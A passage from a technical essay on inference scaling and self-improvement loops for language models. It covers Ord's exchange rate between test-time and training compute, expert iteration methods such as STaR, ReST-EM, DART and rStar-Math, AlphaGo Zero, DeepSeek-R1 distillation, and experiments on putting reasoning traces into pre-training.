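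### Ord's rule of thumb and where it breaks

Ord condensed this work into a formula in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of test-time compute

If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is given 100 times its usual test-time compute, the formula gives 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 26.4, so it should perform like a model trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much. This result is sensitive to the coefficient of 0.7. Ord reads the earlier measurements as supporting anything from 0.5 to 1, which would make the extra test-time compute equivalent to between 10 and 100 times the training compute. Jones's rate in Hex corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.85, or 50 times the training compute.

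The formula has no upper limit. In Ord's example, a 10,000-fold increase in test-time compute makes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. He warns, however, that many methods reach a plateau, and that most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a GPT-4-level model. As a sign that plateaus now come at higher levels of compute, he points to a chart on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini and was still improving. But o3 was a different model with more training, so the chart doesn't show how much test-time compute alone could improve either model.

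The coefficient also varies with the task. Ord expects the largest benefits on tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning or that take them a long time. The coefficient should be close to zero for questions that depend on knowing a particular fact. A teacher that is a generation ahead in algebra may therefore have almost no lead in history.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, sorted published benchmark results by training compute and by tokens used. He did this during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed international limits on training runs. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would imply a coefficient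 of 0.7 and confirm the rule almost exactly. However, 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,000, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is much closer to Jones's fifteenfold.

Even the corrected figure is rough. Models with more training are usually larger and use more computation per token, so counting tokens overstates the extra compute that the weaker models needed. The two groups also contain models made by different developers at different times. The agreement supports a coefficient somewhere in Ord's range but isn't precise enough to show where in that range it falls.

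Ruiloba Portilla avoided the problem of dates by comparing two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token. He suggests that larger models benefit more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks, though two models with three effort levels each are little evidence for this. If he is right, that would favour the loop, since each better model would gain more from amplification on the problems that still matter.

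He also grouped models by the half-year of their release. In every period, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, though on most benchmarks that number grew over time. A fixed coefficient can therefore hold only over a limited range, which depends on the model.

### What reasoning models gained from longer answers

Another way to measure the exchange is to compare reasoning models with the ordinary models they were probably built from, as Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI did in 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The typical estimate across three science and mathematics benchmarks was around ten times as much, with a similar result for Anthropic's Claude models, though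 individual estimates ranged from one to a hundred times. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg could estimate separately how much reasoning training and extra thinking contributed to the gain. They assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and concluded that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about three. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times as long, which under Ord's rule would correspond to a factor of five to eight. The measured benefit is lower, but the estimates are too uncertain to reject the rule.

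As they acknowledge, their division credits training with some of the benefit of longer answers, because even without extended thinking, the newer Claude wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Ord used the same data to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it at its own answer length. That gap is the gain from training at a fixed answer length, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

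| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The figure for the mock AIME is the least reliable, because the older model scored close to zero, and a straight-line fit can't hold at scores that low. Ord reports that with S-shaped curves, the gain at equal length is still much smaller than the gain from longer answers. But he examined only one pair of models, and the two gains are not independent. Both required reinforcement learning, since the older model had not learned to use reasoning traces up to 30 times as long.

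On the hardest MATH problems, training raised the model's score by only six points at a given answer length, and the other 28 points came only with longer answers. For a loop like Ord's to work, the distilled student would have to learn to gain most of those 28 points with short answers. We can't tell from Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether that is possible, because Anthropic trained it to reason at length.

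On some tasks, reasoning produces little gain to transfer. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined. Gains were very small for creative fiction and for guessing a photograph's location. Both tasks are harder to train for than mathematics, though they are unsure whether that explains the smaller gains.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

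Reinforcement learning already moves some of the benefit of long reasoning into a model's parameters, so its efficiency matters for the loop. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in test-time compute requires increasing reinforcement-learning compute about 10,000-fold. He derived this from the two plots in OpenAI's o1 announcement. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that each axis covered about two orders of magnitude.

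On the test-time plot, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the training plot, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or roughly half as many points per tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points through training would therefore take four tenfold increases (10,000 times as much compute) instead of two (100 times). The 10,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the rounded percentages give 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,000 times as much compute. Because Ord compares multiples, his ratio holds even if the two axes cover very different absolute amounts of compute, though those amounts do affect cost.

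Ord found some support in a later OpenAI plot, which shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased by four orders of magnitude. He also compared released models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as his estimate implies. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but this comparison is weaker because OpenAI had not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and Ord assumed another tenfold increase.

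Ord then estimated how much reinforcement learning compute would have to grow to match the gain from one GPT generation, which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. He treated that 100-fold increase as equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute, and therefore to a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He cites both Jones and Epoch AI for the 1,000-fold figure, but Jones's rate gives about 225. Using 225 would reduce the final figure to about 50,000, one-twentieth of Ord's estimate.

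Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because it started as a tiny part of training. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Grok 4 appeared to have reached that point by July 2025, based on a chart from xAI. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could soon no longer be scaled up with so little extra compute. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their scores also reflect changes in pre-training and algorithms, so they can't be used to test his estimate directly.

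Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) largely agrees, saying that where a model can solve a task at all with more test-time compute, that often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. Its first objection is that the expense falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. The report estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

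This fall makes each increase in test-time compute less of a burden over time, though it doesn't contradict Ord's 10,000-fold ratio. It also makes an amplified teacher of a given quality cheaper to run. Some of the fall comes from distillation, but Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and may perform better on benchmarks than in practice.

Epoch AI also objects that the evidence on reinforcement learning is limited. Ord relied on a few points from plots without numbers, and better training methods could change the slope. In one experiment with far less compute, one algorithm improved more than twice as fast as another for the same proportional increase in compute. A slope twice as steep would reduce Ord's ratio from 10,000 to 100 and remove the disadvantage. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether current methods come close to doubling the slope, so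 the o1 plots, though good evidence about o1, are weaker evidence about a loop in 2026.

Ord and Epoch AI agree that reinforcement learning can make a model able to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. Epoch AI also accepts Ord's argument that this happens largely because the model learns to use longer outputs productively, so the new tasks still take a lot of test-time compute to solve. Its examples include many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Before the training, p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, was effectively zero on such tasks, so there is no exchange rate to calculate. This matters for the loop because a search that never succeeds produces no solution to train on.

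In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord also argued that reinforcement learning improves only some abilities, mainly those with verifiable rewards. He added that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost could keep rising even while the cost of each gain grows very quickly.

### More tokens for models and more time for people

In 2026 Ord also asked whether ten times as many tokens help a model as much as ten times as much time helps a person. The comparison has to include longer tasks for models, because a person with ten times as long can take on a longer project. The o1 plot shows accuracy rising more and more slowly as the model spends longer on the same exam, but people also gain less from each extra hour on it, so the plot doesn't show that models benefit less than people do.

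*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates spending more compute on a fixed task from spending more because the task is larger. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete with about a 50% success rate. According to the post, the compute for a task should grow roughly in proportion to this length, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would take a model about ten times as many tokens, though the model may gain a slight advantage or disadvantage as tasks get longer. If growth is proportional, the model's cost relative to a person's stays the same. If a task ten times as long instead took 30 times as many tokens, that relative cost would triple with each tenfold increase in length.

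Ord's 0.7 rule doesn't apply to tokens that a model needs only because the task is long. Suppose a model uses 100 times as many tokens to write a program that is 100 times as long. The rule would imply that it has the ability of a model trained with 25 times as much compute, although it may be performing no better than usual. An estimate of the teacher's lead should therefore compare different amounts of test-time compute on the same tasks.

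The difference also limits how much test-time compute distillation can save. A numerical answer to a mathematics problem could in principle take a single token, so a student model might learn to skip nearly all of its teacher's work. On a software project, the student can learn to avoid false starts, but it still has to write the code.

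## Turning successful searches into training examples

A model's gains from extra test-time compute help the next model only if training passes some of them on. The usual method is expert iteration, in which a model searches for solutions, a verifier picks the good ones, and the model trains on them before searching again. Ord's repeated version of the loop is one form of expert iteration. The method is older than reasoning models, and its greatest success so far is in Go.

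### Expert iteration, step by step

For problems with known answers, one round works as follows.

1. Sample: the current model, M_k, writes many reasoning traces for each problem.
2. Check: a verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests.
3. Select: a program discards the traces that failed, and may limit how many it keeps per problem.
4. Clean: an optional editing step removes false starts or fixes the format.
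5. Train: fine-tuning on the remaining traces produces M_{k+1}. Some developers continue from M_k, while others restart from the original model.
6. Repeat: M_{k+1} attempts the problems again, including those that M_k failed.

The limit in step 3 matters because easy problems produce far more successful traces than hard ones. If a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in 2%, a hundred attempts at each yield about 50 successful traces for the first and two for the second.

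Write p_k(r, y | x) for the probability that M_k responds to problem x with reasoning r and answer y, and s_k(x) for the probability that its answer is correct. Before any cleaning or limit, the selected traces follow the distribution

q_k(r, y | x) = p_k(r, y | x) / s_k(x) if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The selected traces follow the model's own distribution, conditioned on the answer being correct. Training then lowers the average of −log p(r, y | x) over these traces. Selection multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, 1/s_k(x), which is 50 for a problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts. Selection can't add a trace that the model would never write, and it favours sound reasoning over lucky guesses only to the extent that sound reasoning is more often correct.

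Suppose that training reproduced q₀ perfectly on these problems and changed nothing else. M₁ would then solve every problem that M₀ had solved, and on the first attempt, but the developers already had those answers. A second round would change nothing, because every trace M₁ wrote for those problems would pass the check, so q₁ would equal p₁. Expert iteration can therefore keep improving the model only if training transfers, meaning that practice on solved problems raises s(x) for other problems.

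A problem the model never solves supplies no trace. If s(x) is 0.001, a hundred attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a correct one. If practice on other problems raises s(x) to 0.01, the chance rises to 63%, and the problem will probably enter the next round's training data.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. The network can choose a move in a single run, without looking ahead. In training, both players use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies. The search concentrates on moves to which the network assigns a high probability and uses the network's predictions of the winner to evaluate the resulting positions. After thousands of runs of the network, the search produces better move probabilities than the network did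 at the start.

According to the account in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the program plays 25,000 games against itself in each round, and the network then trains on them. Let p(a) be the network's probability for move a, and π(a) the probability after the search. Let v be the network's prediction of the result, and z the actual result, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training lowers

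(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

The squared term trains the network to judge positions more accurately. The sum trains it to immediately suggest moves that it previously found only by searching. The improved network then makes the search better in the next round. Unlike selecting correct traces, this method also uses lost games, because they still record which moves the search preferred in each position.

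After 36 hours, the program was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and by 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to zero. Training continued for 40 days and 29 million games, or more than 1,100 rounds of 25,000 games. The final ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
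| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, network alone | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's network played at about the level of a human professional without looking ahead, and search added another 2,130 Elo points. Distillation reached its limit when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's moves, although amplification through search still produced much better moves than the network's own. If language models plateau in the same way, the best results will still need a lot of test-time compute, and the final model, which uses little, will be good but much weaker than its teacher.

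### What Go has that language lacks

Go has exact rules, so a search can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. A language model exploring a line of reasoning has to write each step itself, and a mistake in one step carries into the steps that follow. A Go move also has at most 361 possible points, while a reasoning step can be any sentence, so a search over reasoning covers a much smaller share of the possibilities.

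Every game of Go ends with a winner, and a program can determine with certainty who won. Among language tasks, only some in mathematics and programming have results that a program can check almost as reliably.

AlphaGo Zero also always had a suitable opponent. Both players used the same network, so they improved together and each could expect to win about half of the games. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. The model solves more of the problems on every attempt and has less to learn from them, while the hardest ones may still yield no training examples. The developers then have to find new problems of the right difficulty.

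Finally, the network only had to get better at Go, whereas a language model that practises on competition problems is supposed to improve at work that nobody can easily check.

### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied expert iteration to the reasoning of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They gave it about ten worked examples in the prompt and had it write one reasoning trace for each training problem. A program kept the traces with correct answers. To avoid overfitting, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on these traces in every round instead of continuing from the latest version.

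They describe this as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write J for the model's expected number of correct answers. The direction in which the parameters should change to increase it is

∇J = Σ_x E[ 1(y is correct) · ∇ log p(r, y | x) ]

Failed attempts contribute zero, and the filter likewise removes them. In the notation above, each problem's term equals s(x) times the average over the selected traces. Pure reinforcement learning of this kind therefore gives less weight to problems the model rarely solves, while keeping one trace per solved problem weights all solved problems equally.

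Training a model on problems it has solved can help it solve harder ones. In tests on addition, the model generally did poorly on sums of n digits until it had become good at sums of n − 1 digits. Zelikman and colleagues sped this up by showing the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asking for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt in the training data, as if the model had found the solution by itself. With these hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 answers without reasoning. When they added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen.

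On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted to reason and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8%, or 72.5% with hints, almost matching the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger. A correct answer on this test is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a guess among five options is right about 20% of the time and the filter also keeps traces that reach the right answer by luck.

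The gain was smaller on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds, and to 10.7% after ten more with hints. By the end, the model was training on only about a quarter of the problems because it had no correct trace for the rest. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied samples made the resulting models worse. It produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written working became meaningless. For a weak model, a larger search may therefore lower the quality of the training data even as it solves more problems.

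ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, samples many solutions per problem, filters them by correctness and fine-tunes on the rest. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats it and STaR as the same basic approach, which needs questions and answers but no human-written reasoning. The "EM" in the name stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, and it explains why a round should help. For any problem that the model sometimes solves, and any new parameters θ,

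log s_θ(x) ≥ E_{q_k}[log p_θ(r, y | x)] + H(q_k)

where H(q_k) is the entropy, or spread, of the selected traces and does not depend on θ. For the current model, the two sides are equal. Training that increases the right-hand side must therefore increase the left-hand side as well, so success on the training problems can't fall on average. The guarantee assumes unlimited samples and covers only problems with some chance of success. Whether the model gets better at anything else is still a question for experiments. Singh and colleagues tested PaLM 2 models on mathematics and programming, and found that this training beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

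### Traces for problems that the model fails

In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues tried to get training data from problems that ordinary sampling misses. Their method, DART, starts with a failed trace and divides it into steps. It then gives step j the score

u(step j) = −(1/j) · Σ log p(token)

with the sum taken over the tokens of that step. A high score means that the model was unsure while writing the step. Dividing by j favours early steps, where a change can redirect more of the solution. The model sees the correct answer and proposes a different approach for a high-scoring step, then finishes the solution without seeing the answer. In STaR, by contrast, the model can see the answer while it writes the entire trace, which makes it easier to invent a justification.

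One experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,200 problems that the model had failed with its default answer. Eight new attempts per problem produced at least one correct trace for 35% of the problems, and DART did so for 48%. DART used 39% more computation per problem, so the two methods used almost the same amount per newly solved problem. DART also solved some problems on which 512 independent attempts had failed. Whether a problem yields a correct trace therefore depends on the search method as well as the model.

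To test the value of the traces, they fine-tuned the same Llama model on several collections, which all started from the same 16,000 problems and included the correct default answers. In the scores below, a test problem counts as solved if the default answer or any of 32 further samples is correct.

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–23 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
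| Correct default answers only | 87.7% | 19.6% | 23.5% |
| With eight new attempts at failed problems | 87.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| With one answer-guided trace per failed problem, as in STaR | 88.1% | 20.0% | 26.5% |
| With DART traces | 88.0% | 24.3% | 28.1% |

Much of the improvement came from problems that the model could already solve on its first attempt. This is direct evidence of transfer, and it fits the claim that a model can improve by training on its own output if it has questions with known answers. Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish its solutions and present the answer properly.

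The additional value of the hard problems is less certain. DART had the highest score in all four AIME comparisons across two sets of training problems, but the ranges overlap widely. Aichberger and colleagues also trained only once on each collection, used the test scores to choose the best checkpoint, and did not make the collections the same size.

### rStar-Math's four rounds

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes rStar-Math, a system that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that brought tree search back into the training loop. It improves two models together. One proposes solution steps, each with an explanation and Python code, and a program runs the code to check the step. The other is a process reward model that guides the search. Monte Carlo tree search explores many combinations of steps, and both models train on the results before the next round.

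rStar-Math used 747,000 mathematics problems and generated millions of solutions over four rounds. A version with seven billion parameters scored 90.0% on MATH, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview, and solved 53.3% of AIME problems. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 58.8% on MATH. But rStar-Math also searches when it answers test questions, so the gain over the starting model reflects both training and additional test-time compute.

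Critics objected that the small models had not begun with their own solutions. A much larger DeepSeek model wrote the training data for the first round, so part of the improvement was ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher. Guan and colleagues ran the four rounds only with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, citing limited computing resources. They trained three other small models on its fourth-round solutions, so those models also learned from a stronger one.

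The later rounds still provide some evidence despite the objection, because the Qwen model generated its own data in them. But the final score doesn't measure how far the model would have come by itself.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, combined reinforcement learning with one large round of selection. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand long reasoning examples to give it a readable style. *Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025) describes this starting data as human-annotated. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems with checkable answers.

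DeepSeek then used rejection sampling, generating many new traces with the reinforcement-trained model and discarding the wrong and unreadable ones. It went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly three quarters were reasoning traces, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. A final stage of reinforcement learning produced R1.

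Reinforcement learning produced a model that searched better, and its successful searches became training data for a fresh copy of the base model. DeepSeek ran this loop only once and then did more reinforcement learning, so R1's final scores don't show how much this round of selection contributed or whether a second round would have helped.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, without any reinforcement learning. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured average scores of 53.8%, 68.2% and 69.0% on the 2024 AIME for the Qwen students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that its 32-billion-parameter student did much better than a similar Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This strongly supports the claim that a student can learn from a stronger teacher.

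### Traces with wrong final answers

Step 3 of expert iteration assumes that a correct answer indicates a useful trace. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Shape of Thought* (2025) by training models on traces that all ended in wrong answers. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write correct and incorrect solutions, then trained separate copies of smaller models on each kind. Where human-written solutions existed, they trained another copy of each smaller model on those. The table gives the best accuracy of the smallest Gemma student, a two-billion-parameter model.

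| Test | Human solutions | Wrong model traces | Correct model traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Short Python programs | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

Training on wrong traces worked better than training on human solutions wherever Chandra and colleagues could compare the two, but wrong traces matched correct ones only on grade-school mathematics. Each training set in that comparison had only 594 examples. The wrong traces came from problems that the teacher had failed at least once, while the correct ones were a random sample, so the wrong traces probably covered harder problems. That difference alone could explain a lead of two points.

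In Countdown, the goal is to reach a target number by applying a sequence of arithmetic operations to three or four given numbers. All three student models were about twice as accurate after training on 7,131 correct traces as after training on the same number of wrong ones. They could solve almost none of these problems beforehand, and a solution works only if every operation is right. On the grade-school problems, the students may have mainly needed a clear way to set out work they could already do, and a trace with a small mistake is nearly as good for that.

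The traces themselves also help to explain the results. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the Gemma teacher's traces with correct final answers and ten with wrong ones. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one example, the model had to count the ways a student could take English and three of five other courses, two of them in mathematics, with at least one mathematics course required. For programmes with only one mathematics course, the model chose one of the three non-mathematics courses when it should have chosen two. Both choices can be made in three ways, so the total was still right.

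To test how much bad reasoning a student can tolerate, they mixed correct traces with deliberately nonsensical ones. MATH accuracy fell from 23% when none of the traces were nonsensical to 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were and 8% when all of them were. The last figure is below the 12% the model scored before training.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that model-written traces work well as training data partly because they resemble what the student would write. Training on the teacher's paraphrases of the human solutions, rather than the originals, raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for the two-billion-parameter student and from 30% to 37% for the nine-billion-parameter one. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student than the originals. The nonsensical traces were about as predictable as the correct ones yet made the student worse, so a familiar style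 may make a good trace easier to learn from but doesn't make up for bad content.

### A model's own traces against a teacher's

Fan and colleagues compared the two sources on 1,000 questions from the s1 collection. They trained reasoning models either on DeepSeek-R1's traces or on each model's own traces, shortened to suit the difficulty of the problem. To shorten a trace, they showed a non-reasoning model more and more of it until the model could give the correct answer, and kept only that much. If the model could answer without any of the trace, they replaced the reasoning with a brief instruction to answer directly, and if no partial trace was enough, they kept it all.

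The table shows average accuracy and tokens per answer on five mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on its own shortened traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.3%, 19,700 | 51.4%, 11,900 | 56.4%, 13,000 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 40.7%, 13,800 | 43.4%, 13,800 | 40.7%, 9,000 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 48.3%, 12,700 | 51.8%, 13,300 | 48.0%, 8,900 |
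| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 51.6%, 12,700 | 57.2%, 12,700 | 50.9%, 9,200 |

Three of the students had already learned from R1. Training them on more of its traces raised their accuracy by three to six points with little change in output length. Training them on their own shortened traces barely changed accuracy but reduced token use by 27% to 35%. The second result is a modest form of what Ord wants from distillation, which is a similar answer with less test-time compute.

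R1's traces made the small Qwen3 model worse, although it too was trained on only 1,000 examples. This model was already more accurate than the 32-billion-parameter R1 student, so it probably had less to gain from them. The training also shortened its answers by 40%, which may have hurt its accuracy more than the unfamiliar style did. Training on its own traces lowered its average score less, but that average includes one difficult test where the score rose from 10.3% to 20.5%. On the other four tests, it fell by an average of 6.2 points.

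Fan and colleagues changed the source and the length of the traces at the same time, so the experiment can't show which source produces better training data. Testing that would require full-length traces from both models on the same problems.

### Complete traces, shortened traces and different teachers

Branwen proposed removing the dead ends from a successful search before training on it. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested several ways of shortening traces. Their preferred method was to delete steps from the middle, which often contains repeated checks and abandoned approaches, until about 20% of all tokens were gone.

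This raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on two mathematics tests and one science test from 73.5% to 75.2%, using 1,000 training examples. With 100,000 examples, the average rose from 65.8% to 67.5% for an eight-billion-parameter student and from 59.0% to 60.0% for a four-billion-parameter student. The gains are small, and the largest improvement on any test, 4.4 points on AIME, is little more than one problem out of 30. But the average rose for all three students, which suggests that a student doesn't need every step of its teacher's search.

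Rewriting was much more harmful. When Claude Sonnet 4 compressed the traces to their essential content, the 32-billion-parameter student's average fell to 60.1%, below the 70.9% from keeping random steps. Chandra and colleagues found that paraphrasing helped, but their students were much smaller, and their teacher rewrote short human solutions without removing content. Claude removed much of the long reasoning that Hwang and colleagues wanted the student to learn. The result also seems to count against Branwen's editing step, but he wanted a model that needs less search, so a fair test of his proposal would also compare accuracy under a token limit.

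Traces can also be short because the teacher reasons briefly. Shmidman and colleagues took 242,000 mathematics problems that both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had solved. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. The researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on each teacher's responses and counted a test problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

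| Student and test | Trained on gpt-oss | Trained on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo, MATH-500 | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano, MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.0% |

Students of the two teachers reached similar accuracy, but gpt-oss's students wrote less than half as many tokens as R1's on AIME and about a quarter as many on MATH-500. The only large gap in accuracy amounts to two problems out of 30. Allowing eight attempts per problem may also hide differences in single-attempt accuracy. Both training runs used about 11.5 billion tokens, enough to repeat the shorter gpt-oss set about 14 times but the R1 set only about three times. The result therefore shows that brief traces are an efficient use of a fixed training budget, but not that one brief trace is as useful for training as one long trace.

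Results differed far more between the two students than between the two teachers. Mistral-Nemo came out before reasoning models, while Nemotron-Nano's mid-training included R1's traces. With identical fine-tuning data, Nemotron-Nano solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems and Mistral-Nemo at most nine. The models also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the earlier traces, but what a student learned before post-training limits what it can learn from a teacher afterwards.

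## Putting reasoning traces into pre-training

The gap between Nemotron-Nano and Mistral-Nemo suggests that reasoning traces in mid-training help a model later, but the two models differ in many other ways. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran cleaner tests, comparing models that differed only in whether they were trained on reasoning before post-training. The results are relevant to Ord's modest version of the loop, in which synthetic data goes into pre-training once. But in most of the experiments, the reasoning came from a stronger model than the one being trained, so they measure the effect of distillation before post-training.

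### Three techniques

The simplest technique is to mix documents that contain a question, a reasoning trace and an answer into the pre-training corpus. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training each model on a trillion tokens.

Developers can also add generated thoughts to ordinary documents. *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document in which 890 is the answer to a divisibility problem. The document leaves out the several steps of algebra that lead to this number, so a model that has to predict it directly can do little more than memorise it. The added thought spells out those steps.

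The remaining technique applies reinforcement learning earlier in training. The model writes a thought or a continuation of a document, and training makes that output more likely if it helps predict the real text or if a judge prefers it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge and also tried inserting thoughts into text. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) rewarded thoughts that helped predict the real text, without an outside judge.

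| Experiment | Model in training | Amount of training | Source of thoughts or judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akter and colleagues: question-and-trace documents | 8 billion parameters, from scratch | 1 trillion tokens, 20% reasoning data | stronger teachers for the curated traces |
| Wang and colleagues: thoughts after documents | 8 billion, from scratch; open models of 1.5 to 7 billion | 100 billion tokens each | a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
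| Tan and colleagues: thoughts within documents | Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B | up to 11 billion tokens | gpt-oss-120b |
| Tan and colleagues: judged continuations | Llama, 1.4 billion | about 1 billion generated tokens in the main runs | a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, or gpt-oss-120b |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues: rewarded thoughts | Qwen3-1.7B and Nemotron-Nano-12B | 1 billion and 250 million input tokens | the model itself |

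Other open models besides Olmo 3 also have reasoning data in their corpus. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has examples in the style of fine-tuning data in pre-training itself. NVIDIA has also published a pre-training collection of 336 billion tokens of questions and answers, 56% of it mathematics. These recipes show that developers think the data is worth including, but they don't show how the same models would have performed without it.

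### NVIDIA's trillion-token comparison

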